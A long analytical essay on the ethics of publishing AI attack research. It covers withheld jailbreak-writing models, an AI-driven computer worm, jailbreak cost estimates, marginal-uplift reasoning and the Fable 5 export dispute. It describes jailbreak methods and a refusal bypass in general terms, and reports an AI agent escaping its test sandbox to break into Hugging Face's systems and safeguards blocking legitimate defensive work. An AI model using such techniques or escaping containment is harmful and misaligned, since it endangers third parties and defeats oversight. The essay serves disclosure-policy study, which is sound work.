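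A team can also withhold the wrong part. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) presents an attacker model that tries to get other models to bypass their safeguards over several turns. The paper withholds the attack prompts but announces the release of everything else, including the model that wrote them. Owiredu-Ashley trained that model because ordinary models often refuse to write attacks; in early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests. Releasing the model removes that obstacle for anyone who can run it.

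In the test, the attacker succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations with three leading commercial models, too small a sample to show much about its strength. Anyone with the model can produce new prompts, so withholding the old ones stops only people without suitable hardware. Owiredu-Ashley used four expensive data-centre processors to run this one. The hardware requirement is much lower for the small attacker that Limbach and colleagues trained, which was released in the same way.

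### Withholding the design

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, made a different choice about what to withhold. They built a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and ran it with an open-weight model in an isolated network. Their discussion of dual use comes before the introduction. They published the main results and a general account of how the system works, but removed details of how the agent organises its reasoning and which tools it has, and only the team has access to the code.

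This choice follows from Guan and colleagues' finding that the harness, their term for the software around the language model, limits such an agent more than the model's raw ability does. Anyone can already download a capable open-weight model, so a good harness is scarcer and more useful to withhold. The researchers also left out features that would help the worm hide, because they did not need them to show that the threat was real. Few impact statements consider limiting a tool's danger while building it, although this protects against theft and leaks as well as misuse after publication.

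The team plans to publish its test environment and safety precautions so that others can try out defences in secure conditions. It is working with the University of Toronto on a process for vetted researchers to request the code. Before releasing the paper, it consulted several university offices and informed parts of the Canadian government.

For each detail, the team asked how much removing it would hurt other researchers' understanding of the threat. That question is reasonable, but teams will answer it differently. Two groups with similar systems could each publish the part that the other had removed, and a reader of both papers would have the whole design. Guan and colleagues ask for common standards on what to remove, and for independent review of the precautions that keep such experiments contained. They had to work out new procedures with their university because none existed for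 research like this.

Zhuo and colleagues would withhold agents that can hack, but use their discoveries to train and release agents that only detect and repair flaws. They argue that defenders need the hacking agents because criminals can profit from automated attacks even if most of them fail. Developers would confine these agents to cyber ranges, which are closed copies of real networks where everything the agents do is recorded. They would test each version and allow it more or less freedom according to its ability. The paper's impact statement presents this as safer than leaving defenders unprepared.

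The same paper that proposes this plan also argues that access controls fail, because restricted models can leak and other people can copy or independently rebuild them. Zhuo and colleagues could reply, correctly, that imperfect containment still delays misuse, but they seem to promise much more than a delay. It is also hard to build an agent that helps only defenders, because an agent that finds a flaw in order to repair it also shows the user where the flaw is.

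The separation is cleaner when the target is a language model, because a company can release the strengthened model without the attack tool that helped train it.

### How laboratories handle their own attackers

OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent shows what a company can publish under this arrangement. In December 2025, OpenAI described in general terms how it had trained the attacker and gave one worked example, the unwanted resignation letter. It had already sent users an updated agent trained against the new attacks. The company withheld the attacker and its other findings, and it did not publish success rates from before and after the update.

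Part of the automated attacker's strength comes from OpenAI's access to its own browser agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can try it on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. Someone who stole the attacker would lose that advantage but would keep whatever the attacker had learned in training.

The company followed the same policy with GPT-Red, its more powerful successor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its public models so that they don't acquire its attack skills, and that it has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models since GPT-5.3. GPT-Red is reportedly poor at attacks that develop over a long conversation and limited in attacks that use instructions hidden in images. Publishing these weaknesses is useful because it shows outside testers where OpenAI's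 own testing is likely to be thin. It may help attackers for the same reason, but they would probably try conversations and images anyway.

The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that OpenAI considers GPT-Red too dangerous for anyone else to use. OpenAI may well be right, but its decision to withhold the tool is weak evidence of the danger. The company already gets most of the benefit by using the tool itself, and publication would mainly help others, including its competitors, so it would withhold the tool even if the danger were modest.

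The arrangement also leaves other developers' users without protection. A model that has never trained against GPT-Red may have the same weaknesses that OpenAI has removed from its own models. OpenAI could test other companies' models on request without giving them GPT-Red. This would be a form of gated access, and it would make the safety argument for secrecy easier to believe.

### Whether outsiders can check withheld work

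Readers have to take a withheld result on trust. Tech Digest reports that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures for the browser agent had measurably reduced successful attacks. OpenAI has since published figures for GPT-Red, but they come from its own tests with its own attacker.

Outside testers can fill some of the gap. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, received early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI, CAISI's experts later found two new flaws that could, in certain circumstances, have let a skilled attacker get past the product's security protections. The testers did not need OpenAI's internal attacker to find these flaws. Their success shows that a developer's own testing is not enough, however good its tools are.

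Maple and colleagues list other methods, including confidential appendices for reviewers and secure stores of evidence with dated entries. MLCommons keeps its prompts, answers and scores for authorised auditors and researchers. However, it has so far reported only one outside review of the attacks, which one of its own member organisations carried out. A review by an auditor with no stake in the consortium would be more persuasive.

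Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of its description of each flaw that nobody had yet repaired. A hash is a short code computed from the text that does not reveal its contents. When the company later publishes the description, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that the text has not changed. This proves that Anthropic had written the description by the time it published the hash. It does not prove that the flaw is real or serious, which readers can judge only when they see the details.

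These methods can show that a claim is true, but only gated access or publication lets other researchers build on the work.

### Who gets through the gate

Gated access favours people the gatekeeper already knows. Anthropic's first partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, although it also invited open-source maintainers to apply. A university that checks applicants will find it easier to approve a professor at another university than a self-taught researcher, even though independent researchers have contributed much to this field. Governments can also interfere. Happe and colleagues note that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos Preview.

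Strict access rules can make a model unavailable for defence, and Happe and colleagues give an incident from July 2026 as an example. During a test of its hacking ability, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with one of Anthropic's Opus models, but the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked the work, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

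They still recommend that developers restrict access to models with strong hacking abilities and verify customers' identities, though they generally favour open weights because these help defenders. The Hugging Face case does not refute this, but it suggests that defenders should be able to get approval before they need it. Anthropic's programme of October 2026 lets qualifying teams do so. The company has also proposed that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind, which would at least mean that the seller of a model was not alone in deciding who may use it.

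### How hard is it to rebuild a described tool?

Withholding code used to be a substantial obstacle, because turning a research paper into a working program could take an expert weeks. Coding agents have made that work much easier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) uses one agent to read a paper about a jailbreak and write the code, and another to check the code against the paper for missing steps and incorrect settings. *CIPHER* (2026) describes a similar process with separate agents for planning, writing and checking, which can use the original code but does not require it. Both aim to help researchers compare attacks fairly, but an attacker could use the same approach.

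Releasing a program only in compiled form, which people cannot easily read, also offers less protection than it used to. Happe and colleagues point out that language models can now turn such programs back into readable code.

Withholding the code denies a capable attacker very little if the paper contains the complete algorithm and all the settings, so a partial release has to leave out some of those details too. An agent that rebuilds an attack from a paper depends on them, and gaps in the text can slow it down. Guan and colleagues were therefore right to edit the manuscript as well as restrict the code. A team could test its edits by giving the public version to a coding agent in a secure environment and measuring how much of the system the agent recreates. The results would be a better guide than the team's own guess about what a reader could do, although a stronger model might be able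 to recreate more a year later.

Withholding a tool keeps it from far more people when the tool is expensive to rebuild. The search loop behind *Claudini* is simple enough to reproduce from a short description. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker took about ten hours to train on one data-centre processor, using examples from public test sets and others written by a commercial model, so a competent reader could make something similar for a modest sum. Training GPT-Red took far more computing power, and an outsider who had read everything the company has published would still need the money and the engineers to repeat it.

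Withholding a tool may be worthwhile even if others can rebuild it in a month, as long as defenders use that time. Anthropic's partners could repair flaws in their software before other models became as capable. A short delay is less useful to the builders of an open-weight model, because they cannot update the copies that people have already downloaded.

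## Would attackers find the same attacks anyway?

Authors who release an attack tool often say that attackers would find the same attacks without it. They may mean that some attacker could find the attack unaided, or that an attacker will find it soon, so staying silent does little for defenders. The strongest version of the claim is that publishing will not increase the number of attackers who use the attack.

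Suppose that three intelligence services have each discovered how to make a company's email agent forward its users' private messages. A university team discovers the same attack and publishes it with working code, and within a month 400 people have tried the code on strangers' inboxes. The team can truthfully say that some attackers had already found the attack, but the paper increased the number of attackers from three to 403.

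*Claudini*'s impact statement does not specify which of these claims it is making. It is easy to show that somebody could find the attack, because the researchers found it themselves. The harm from publishing depends much more on how many attackers would have found it on their own, and on whether defenders would have used the time gained by withholding it.

Something close to the example has happened with ordinary software. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes an earlier study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, their volume rose by up to a factor of 100,000, though a rise that large was not typical. Attackers had already found every one of these flaws, but disclosure still led to many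 more attacks.

### Who the attackers are

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, studied how attackers use offensive security tools that anyone can download. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he sorted the attackers into three levels of skill. The least skilled copied code they barely understood and often forgot to remove incriminating traces. A middle group, mostly criminals, understood the tools well enough to adapt them. The most sophisticated attackers, many of them state-backed, built public components into their own toolkits.

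The claim that attackers would find an attack anyway is most plausible for a state service, which can pay specialists to look for one. A criminal group may have the skill but has to make a profit. Litvak said that limited resources are a big reason such groups use public tools instead of building their own, so a group often wouldn't develop an attack even if it could. Novices traditionally could not develop attacks and depended on other people's finished tools.

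But even a capable attacker can gain something from a public tool. Turla, a hacking group usually linked to Russian intelligence, had used Metasploit to break into computers for about two years when Litvak presented his work. Because anyone can use Metasploit, the victim of a failed attack could learn almost nothing about who was behind it. A private tool, however good, could not have hidden Turla's identity in this way.

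### How much attackers rely on public tools

Security researchers have argued for years about whether to publish attack tools. Critics say that free tools arm attackers and spare them the cost of developing their own. Supporters say that the tools educate defenders, equip professional testers and bring newcomers into an understaffed industry. Litvak (2020), in *Advanced Pasta Threat*, observed that there was hardly any evidence for either view.

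Litvak tried to supply evidence by looking for reused code. He checked 80 public projects against samples of malicious software that security companies had already attributed to particular groups, and added 29 script-based tools from the companies' reports. Attackers at every level, from ransomware gangs to government agencies, used these tools. They favoured programs for controlling a computer remotely and code libraries for running software inside another program's memory. Borrowing was common, but the study doesn't show what the borrowers would have done if nobody had published the tools. Litvak remained undecided about the ethics.

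Other counts have the same limitation. *Cobalt Strike & Metasploit Tools Were Attacker Favorites in 2020* (Sheridan, 2021) reports that the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers that attackers were using to control infected computers. Two offensive security tools, Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, accounted for 25% of them. That figure is a share of servers, not attackers, and researchers probably recognise a well-known tool more easily than a private one.

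*Kitten or Panda?* (2025) counted the attack groups in two public databases that had at least one program no other group used. The databases list software for only 264 groups, and 213 of those, about four in five, had such a program. The 213 are only 26% of all the groups in the databases, but that low percentage mostly reflects missing records rather than heavy dependence on shared tools.

The same study identified 88 pieces of malicious software that several groups shared. Ten groups used one called gh0st, whose code is public. Two others, 8.t and ShadowPad, reportedly circulate in private among Chinese groups. Attackers evidently pass tools to each other without help from researchers. This partly supports the claim about numbers, although a private exchange reaches fewer people than a public download.

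### What happens after exploit code appears

There is more detailed evidence about exploit code, which is working code that shows how to use a particular software flaw. Volume 7 of the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* (2021) covers 59,695 flaws published between 2017 and 2020. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to repair first, commissioned the study and supplied repair records from nearly 500 organisations. Fortinet, which makes security equipment, contributed data on attacks.

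Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers had therefore exploited about a fifth of the flaws with public code, but less than 3% of the others. But about two thirds of the flaws they exploited had no known public code.

The larger difference was in scale. Exploited flaws with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker remotely run programs on someone else's computer, the activity was nearly 30 times as high. If the code caused even a small part of this difference, the claim about numbers fails for ordinary software.

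Attacks also came an average of 98 days earlier when exploit code came out before the repair than when the repair came first. Cyentia tested whether early code helped defenders by prompting organisations to repair the flaw faster or by helping security companies recognise attacks sooner. Organisations took 63 days on average to repair the flaw, compared with 53 when the repair came first, and security companies were also slower to release detection rules. Cyentia concluded that early code helps attackers more than defenders.

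The evidence does not quite show that publishing exploit code causes attacks, because nobody assigned the code to flaws at random. Researchers and attackers both prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and affect popular software. Sometimes the attacks come first and prompt a researcher to write the code. Once the code is public, security companies also know what to look for, so they may record attacks they would otherwise have missed. Any of these could produce a strong correlation even if no attacker ever ran the published code. Cyentia's own comparison of software makers found only a "fairly loose" relationship between the share of flaws with code and the share that attackers exploited.

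Dates are another weakness in this kind of research. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced the earliest recorded attack for each of 3,756 flaws back to its source. At first, 40% of the dates were wrong because one data collector had logged the publication of exploit code as an attack. Even after they corrected this, 1,041 dates fell on days when a catalogue had added a backlog of old cases. Their data differed from Cyentia's, but the collector's mistake is worrying because it makes attacks appear to follow the release of code when nobody has attacked anything.

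Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, made a somewhat fairer comparison, between flaws that all became public but by different routes. Some discoverers had told everyone at once, and others had first told only the software's maker or security companies. Using 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms, they found that attacks on flaws disclosed to everyone at once began sooner and reached more of the firms, but also ended sooner, and the total was about the same. In a post for the LSE Business Review, they suggest that firms had protected themselves faster, so attackers gave up and moved on.

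This gives some support to publication. But discoverers chose how to disclose their flaws, so the two groups of flaws may have differed from the start. Public disclosure also had a larger effect in periods when many flaws were disclosed together. That matters for automated attack discovery, which can produce new attacks faster than defenders can deal with them.

A more recent study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), comes closer to an experiment. It examined the companies that received Claude Mythos Preview early through Project Glasswing. They began to disclose many more flaws because they had a better model for finding them, rather than because attackers had taken an interest. Their disclosures rose by at least two thirds compared with those of 26 large firms outside China that did not yet have the model, and the number of their flaws with public exploit code rose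 about as much. But the number of their flaws that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month.

Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws from those available. The counts are small, so they rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate change. The flaws the model added may also have been less useful to attackers than the ones people used to find.

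If Mosk is right about capacity, one more published attack may add little harm, because attackers already have more attacks than they can use. A tool that automates attackers' work is different because it increases their capacity. None of these studies measured the effect of releasing such a tool.

### What it costs to jailbreak a leading model

The best recent evidence on whether attackers can already jailbreak AI models comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests the models' safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreaking techniques, nearly all from papers, code repositories and online communities. Software combined them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and experts put together another 500. In July 2026 the team tried the jailbreaks on four leading models, using requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear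 or explosive weapons. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
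| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The cost for Grok was $24 for cyberattacks alone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, cautions that these figures apply to an attacker who already has its toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would first have to collect the techniques and write the software, and could not just copy old prompts, because companies block the ones that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the techniques for this reason, and regard published jailbreaks as a source of ideas more than of ready-made attacks.

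A moderately skilled attacker could probably find a working jailbreak for Grok or Gemini quickly and cheaply, so one more paper about jailbreaking them would change little. But combinations of public techniques did not work on Claude or GPT, so a new method that did would give most attackers something they could not put together from what was already public.

FAR.AI's test left out the methods most likely to do this, because it excluded any attack that repeatedly adjusts itself to a live target. That ruled out Boundary Point Jailbreaking and the 2023 white-box method that much of *Claudini*'s library builds on. The zeros in the table therefore don't prove security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention that someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that at least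 one person could do it, but again it is very little evidence of how many could.

Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker can try another model when one refuses. This weakens the case for withholding a jailbreak of a well-protected model, unless that model can give help that poorly protected ones cannot. The argument does not apply to prompt injection, because the victim chooses the model. An attacker who wants a particular company's emails has to defeat whatever agent that company uses.

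The argument that the techniques are already public is also somewhat circular, since they are public because earlier researchers and hobbyists published them. *Claudini*'s agents relied on such work, and a human attacker without FAR.AI's sources would presumably struggle too. Although each author can correctly say that one more paper makes little difference, the combined effect of all the papers is large.

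### Documented misuse in 2026

Reports of real attacks give some idea of which methods attackers choose. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software. The analysts matched each of the 13,873 actions they recorded to a category in ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

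The attackers did become more dangerous. Anthropic rated 33% of the cases in the first half of the period as medium or high risk, and 56% in the second half. Much of the increase came from people who used AI to move around inside networks they had already entered, which used to require expertise. The case with the highest risk score, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, involved about as many techniques as medium-risk cases, but it stood out because an AI agent had coordinated them.

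Anthropic's next report covers December 2025 to August 2026. In most of its hacking cases, according to The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* (2026), agents carried out the work while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. Anthropic concluded that someone with limited expertise can probably use publicly available agent frameworks for operations that once needed specialists. This suggests that published tools reach people who could not have built them, which is evidence against the claim about numbers, at least for agents that attack ordinary software. But Anthropic picked these cases for their novelty, so they do not show how common such attacks are.

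State-backed attackers can build their own automation. LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks, conventional weapons development* (2026) describes a group whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used AI at nearly every stage of its operations against Ukrainian targets. It also built a system that, when security software detected the group's malicious code, rewrote the code until it escaped detection.

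Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and with planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025*, an article on the site iAfrica, reports that Google had not seen any state-backed group directly attack a leading model. Such groups mainly used AI for technical research, deceptive emails and malicious software.

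None of these accounts mentions an attacker who ran a search algorithm like *Claudini*'s or trained a model to write jailbreaks. Most describe familiar techniques that AI made faster or easier. This suggests that research on automated jailbreaking has not yet helped real attackers much, but the evidence is limited. Anthropic and Google mainly learn about attackers who use their services and get caught. An attacker who ran such an algorithm on a private copy of an open-weight model would leave no record at either company.

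### Capable attackers and everyone else

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that capable attackers do not need new tools, because a skilled team with enough resources can already break into any organisation by traditional means. He tells doubters to ask anyone who has paid for a test of their own defences. Saxe is arguing against restrictions on AI models, but his reasoning also applies to publishing attack research. If the best attackers already succeed, a new tool can do little for them, whereas defenders, who are losing, have good reason to adopt it quickly.

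He adds that attackers have had AI capable of writing deceptive messages for several years, but it has not transformed how they work. They can also remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones. He therefore thinks that refusing attackers a commercial model achieves little and mostly deprives defenders.

Saxe may well be right about the most capable attackers, but even if they can break into any organisation, they may not have time to break into all of them. A tool that saves a skilled team a week on each target lets it attack more targets. His argument also doesn't cover attackers who lack skill or funding.

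*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by the research organisation RAND in which 157 participants below expert level attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Half could use leading AI models from 2025. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. So when the trial ended in January 2026, novices still could not do what Saxe's skilled teams could, and a finished attacking tool would have given them an ability they lacked.

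That conclusion held for only a few months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total, using models available in April 2026. The instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. Unskilled attackers used to need code written by someone more skilled, but an agent can now write it for them.

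"They would find it anyway" has become a better argument, even about novices, for attacks that a public agent can already carry out. Releasing another tool for the same job gives novices little. But public agents also increase the effect of publishing something they cannot yet do, since an agent can apply a paper for a novice who does not understand it.

Saxe could fairly reply that RAND's simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and that real defenders have the same agents. Sperisen and colleagues say so too. Cheap attacks on an unguarded practice network are less like successful attacks on a bank than like attacks on a small business that has left a known flaw unrepaired and has nobody watching its network. Sperisen and colleagues think novices will be able to exploit many such systems very soon, if they can't already.

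## How much does a publication add? Measuring marginal uplift

Marginal uplift is the difference between what attackers can do after a publication and what they could have done without it, which is the baseline. Readers can't check a claim about uplift unless its author states the baseline, which can change within months. A guide to breaking into RAND's simulated networks would have helped novices far more in January 2026 than in April, when a public agent could do the work.

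An increase in ability is not yet an amount of harm. The harm also depends on how many people use the new ability, what each success costs the victims and how defenders respond. A simple formula combines these:

Net harm = Σ (N × Δp × H) − D

N is the number of attackers of one type, such as novices or criminal groups. Δp is the change in each attacker's chance of success due to publication, and H is the harm of a success. Σ adds the product N × Δp × H across all types of attacker. D is the harm that defenders avert because of the publication. All terms cover the same period, such as the year after publication, and a positive total means that publication does more harm than good.

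Papers on attacks usually report a success rate rather than Δp. An attack that works 90% of the time adds nothing for someone who already has another that works as often on the same target. The formula also needs a separate Δp for each type of attacker.

### Two flaws, with invented numbers

Suppose a team discovers an attack that makes a company's invoice-paying AI agent send money to a stranger. All numbers in this example are invented.

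| Type of attacker | Number | Rise in chance of success, per four weeks | Harm of one success | Added harm, per four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State services | 5 | 1 percentage point | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Criminal groups | 200 | 2 percentage points | $500,000 | $2 million |
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.1 percentage points | $20,000 | $0.2 million |

Publication therefore adds $2.7 million of harm every four weeks while the flaw stays open. Suppose also that a few attackers already use the trick to steal $1 million every four weeks, and that the agent's maker doesn't know about it.

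If the maker reads the paper and repairs the flaw in four weeks, publication adds $2.7 million of harm. But the repair also stops the older thefts for the remaining 48 weeks of the year, which prevents $12 million of harm, so publication reduces harm by $9.3 million overall.

If nobody can repair the flaw, the added harm continues all year and totals $35.1 million. Some companies read the paper and require a person to approve each payment, which averts $3 million. Publication now causes a net harm of $32.1 million, although the attackers and the uplift are the same as before. With these numbers, publishing does more good than harm only if the repair arrives within about 14 weeks.

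The favourable result for the repairable flaw depends on the thefts that were already happening. If nobody had been using the flaw, and nobody would have found it that year, the repair would prevent no losses and publication would cause $2.7 million of harm. It also depends on comparing publication with silence. If a private message to the maker would have produced the same repair in the same four weeks, the $12 million benefit comes from telling the maker, and publishing adds only the $2.7 million of harm.

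For the flaw that nobody can repair, whether to publish depends on the uplift. If a public agent could already find the trick for anyone who asked, publication might raise the attackers' chances by only a twentieth as much. The added harm would then be about $1.8 million, less than the $3 million in harm that cautious companies avert, so publishing would be slightly better than not publishing.

The value of H can change which group of attackers adds the most harm. Novices make up 98% of the attackers in the table but cause 7% of the added harm. If each of their successes did $1 million of damage, as it might if the attack gave them help with a weapon, they would add $10 million of harm every four weeks, four times as much as the other two groups together.

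Nobody has reliable figures for most of these quantities. The formula is still useful because it shows an author which figure the decision depends on, and that figure is often missing from the impact statement. A team can measure something close to Δp in a laboratory by giving a public coding agent a target and everything already published about attacking it, then repeating the test with the new paper added. *Claudini* ran a similar test in reverse by removing most of its agents' library. Such a test would not measure how many people would try to attack, but it would be better evidence than an assurance that the new attack is not much stronger than the old ones.

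### Marginal risk in the debate over open models

This kind of reasoning entered AI policy largely through the debate over whether companies should release open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) defined marginal risk as the additional risk that open models pose to society, compared with closed models or older technology. For example, a language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so may a web search, so a study that tests only the model can't show whether it adds risk.

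The framework from Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues graded seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the analyses incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

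Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases, one of which was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzers and Metasploit, and defenders could run the same tools on their own code first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search successfully with open models, so they judged the marginal risk to be low. They reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images of real people. Users can tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models run on a phone or laptop, and victims had already been documented.

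The conclusion about software flaws has held up poorly. Mythos Preview, a closed model, has since automated much of the search for them, and open models are not far behind. But Kapoor and colleagues had stated that their conclusion assumed the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. A reader in 2026 can therefore see which assumption failed and redo the analysis, which most impact statements don't allow.

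It is harder to decide what counts as evidence. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of an open model cannot normally see how people use it, so misuse is difficult to document in the cases the framework was built for. "No known misuse" may mean only that nobody could have noticed it. The same is true of an attack tool that people download. The framework puts the burden of proof on people who claim that a release is dangerous, and some of its 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Their reasoning may still be right, but a different group might have put the burden on the developer.

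Kapoor and colleagues also caution that the framework cannot settle a decision to release, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of withholding. It also does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The term D in the uplift formula partly fills the first gap but does not address the second.

According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models do not systematically compare them with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison made on the day of release does not establish how much harm the release could eventually cause.

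### When the baseline moves

A conference might accept any attack paper that raises a criminal group's chance of success by no more than one percentage point. If thirty papers in a row each raise it by one point, they all pass because each adds little risk beyond the one before, but together they raise the group's chance of success from 2% to 32%.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two ways to measure the risk a new AI model adds. A company can compare the model with a world without modern AI, for instance one with the technology of 2023, or with a world that already contains the most dangerous models available. They found that companies' safety policies use these comparisons inconsistently. They warn that if companies move towards the second, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

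*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines an especially weak form of the second comparison. As of October 2025, the safety policies of at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. On this reasoning, a company might relax its protections because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

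They also dispute the assumption that one more risky model leaves the total risk unchanged. Some risks grow with the number of users, and people can combine two models to do what neither could do alone. *Claudini*'s library of attack methods is a clear example of the second effect, because the methods were published one at a time but together made its agents far more capable.

The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* makes the objection more bluntly. It argues that a company can get any increase in risk approved by taking it in smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% a month add 10% between them. It concedes that this sum is too high when the risks overlap. Attack papers can overlap too, since ten that break the same filter in slightly different ways may help an attacker little more than one would.

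For a single author deciding whether to publish, today's baseline is still the right one. If twenty-nine papers are already public, withholding the thirtieth does not undo them, and using a 2023 baseline would mean blaming its author for their contribution. A conference that accepts all thirty can also ask authors to report the uplift against a fixed date, so that it can notice when the total has become too large even though no single paper stands out.

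An author should also choose the baseline for comparison carefully. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against comparing a new model with every other model available, because some widely copied ones have inadequate safeguards and can already do significant harm. Almost nothing will seem to add risk if the baseline is the most dangerous tool already available.

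### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, one of the most capable public models went offline for almost three weeks because of a disagreement about uplift. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

Researchers at Amazon then reported that they had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of security flaws, described their work in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave three Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its answers into scripts that tested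 the fixes, which took several manual steps. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

US officials took a much graver view. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites administration officials as saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking ability. On 12 June the Commerce Department prohibited access by foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut off both models for everyone. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that listed military intelligence users in China and Russia among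 his concerns. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

On the day of the order, Anthropic said that the findings it had seen were harmless or minor and gave "no Mythos-specific uplift". It later tested this claim on weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of the exploit.

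Moussouris went further and argued that the researchers had not bypassed a safeguard. Defenders routinely ask a model to repair code, explain why the repair matters and write a test for it, and she thought no company could remove this ability without making its model worse at defence. She helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she is well qualified to judge. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper. She has said the company is not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

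Many other specialists agreed with Moussouris. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the signatories disputed that Fable gave a unique "uplift" and noted that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. The number of signatories is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Moussouris believed at the time that she was the only outside expert who had read the paper.

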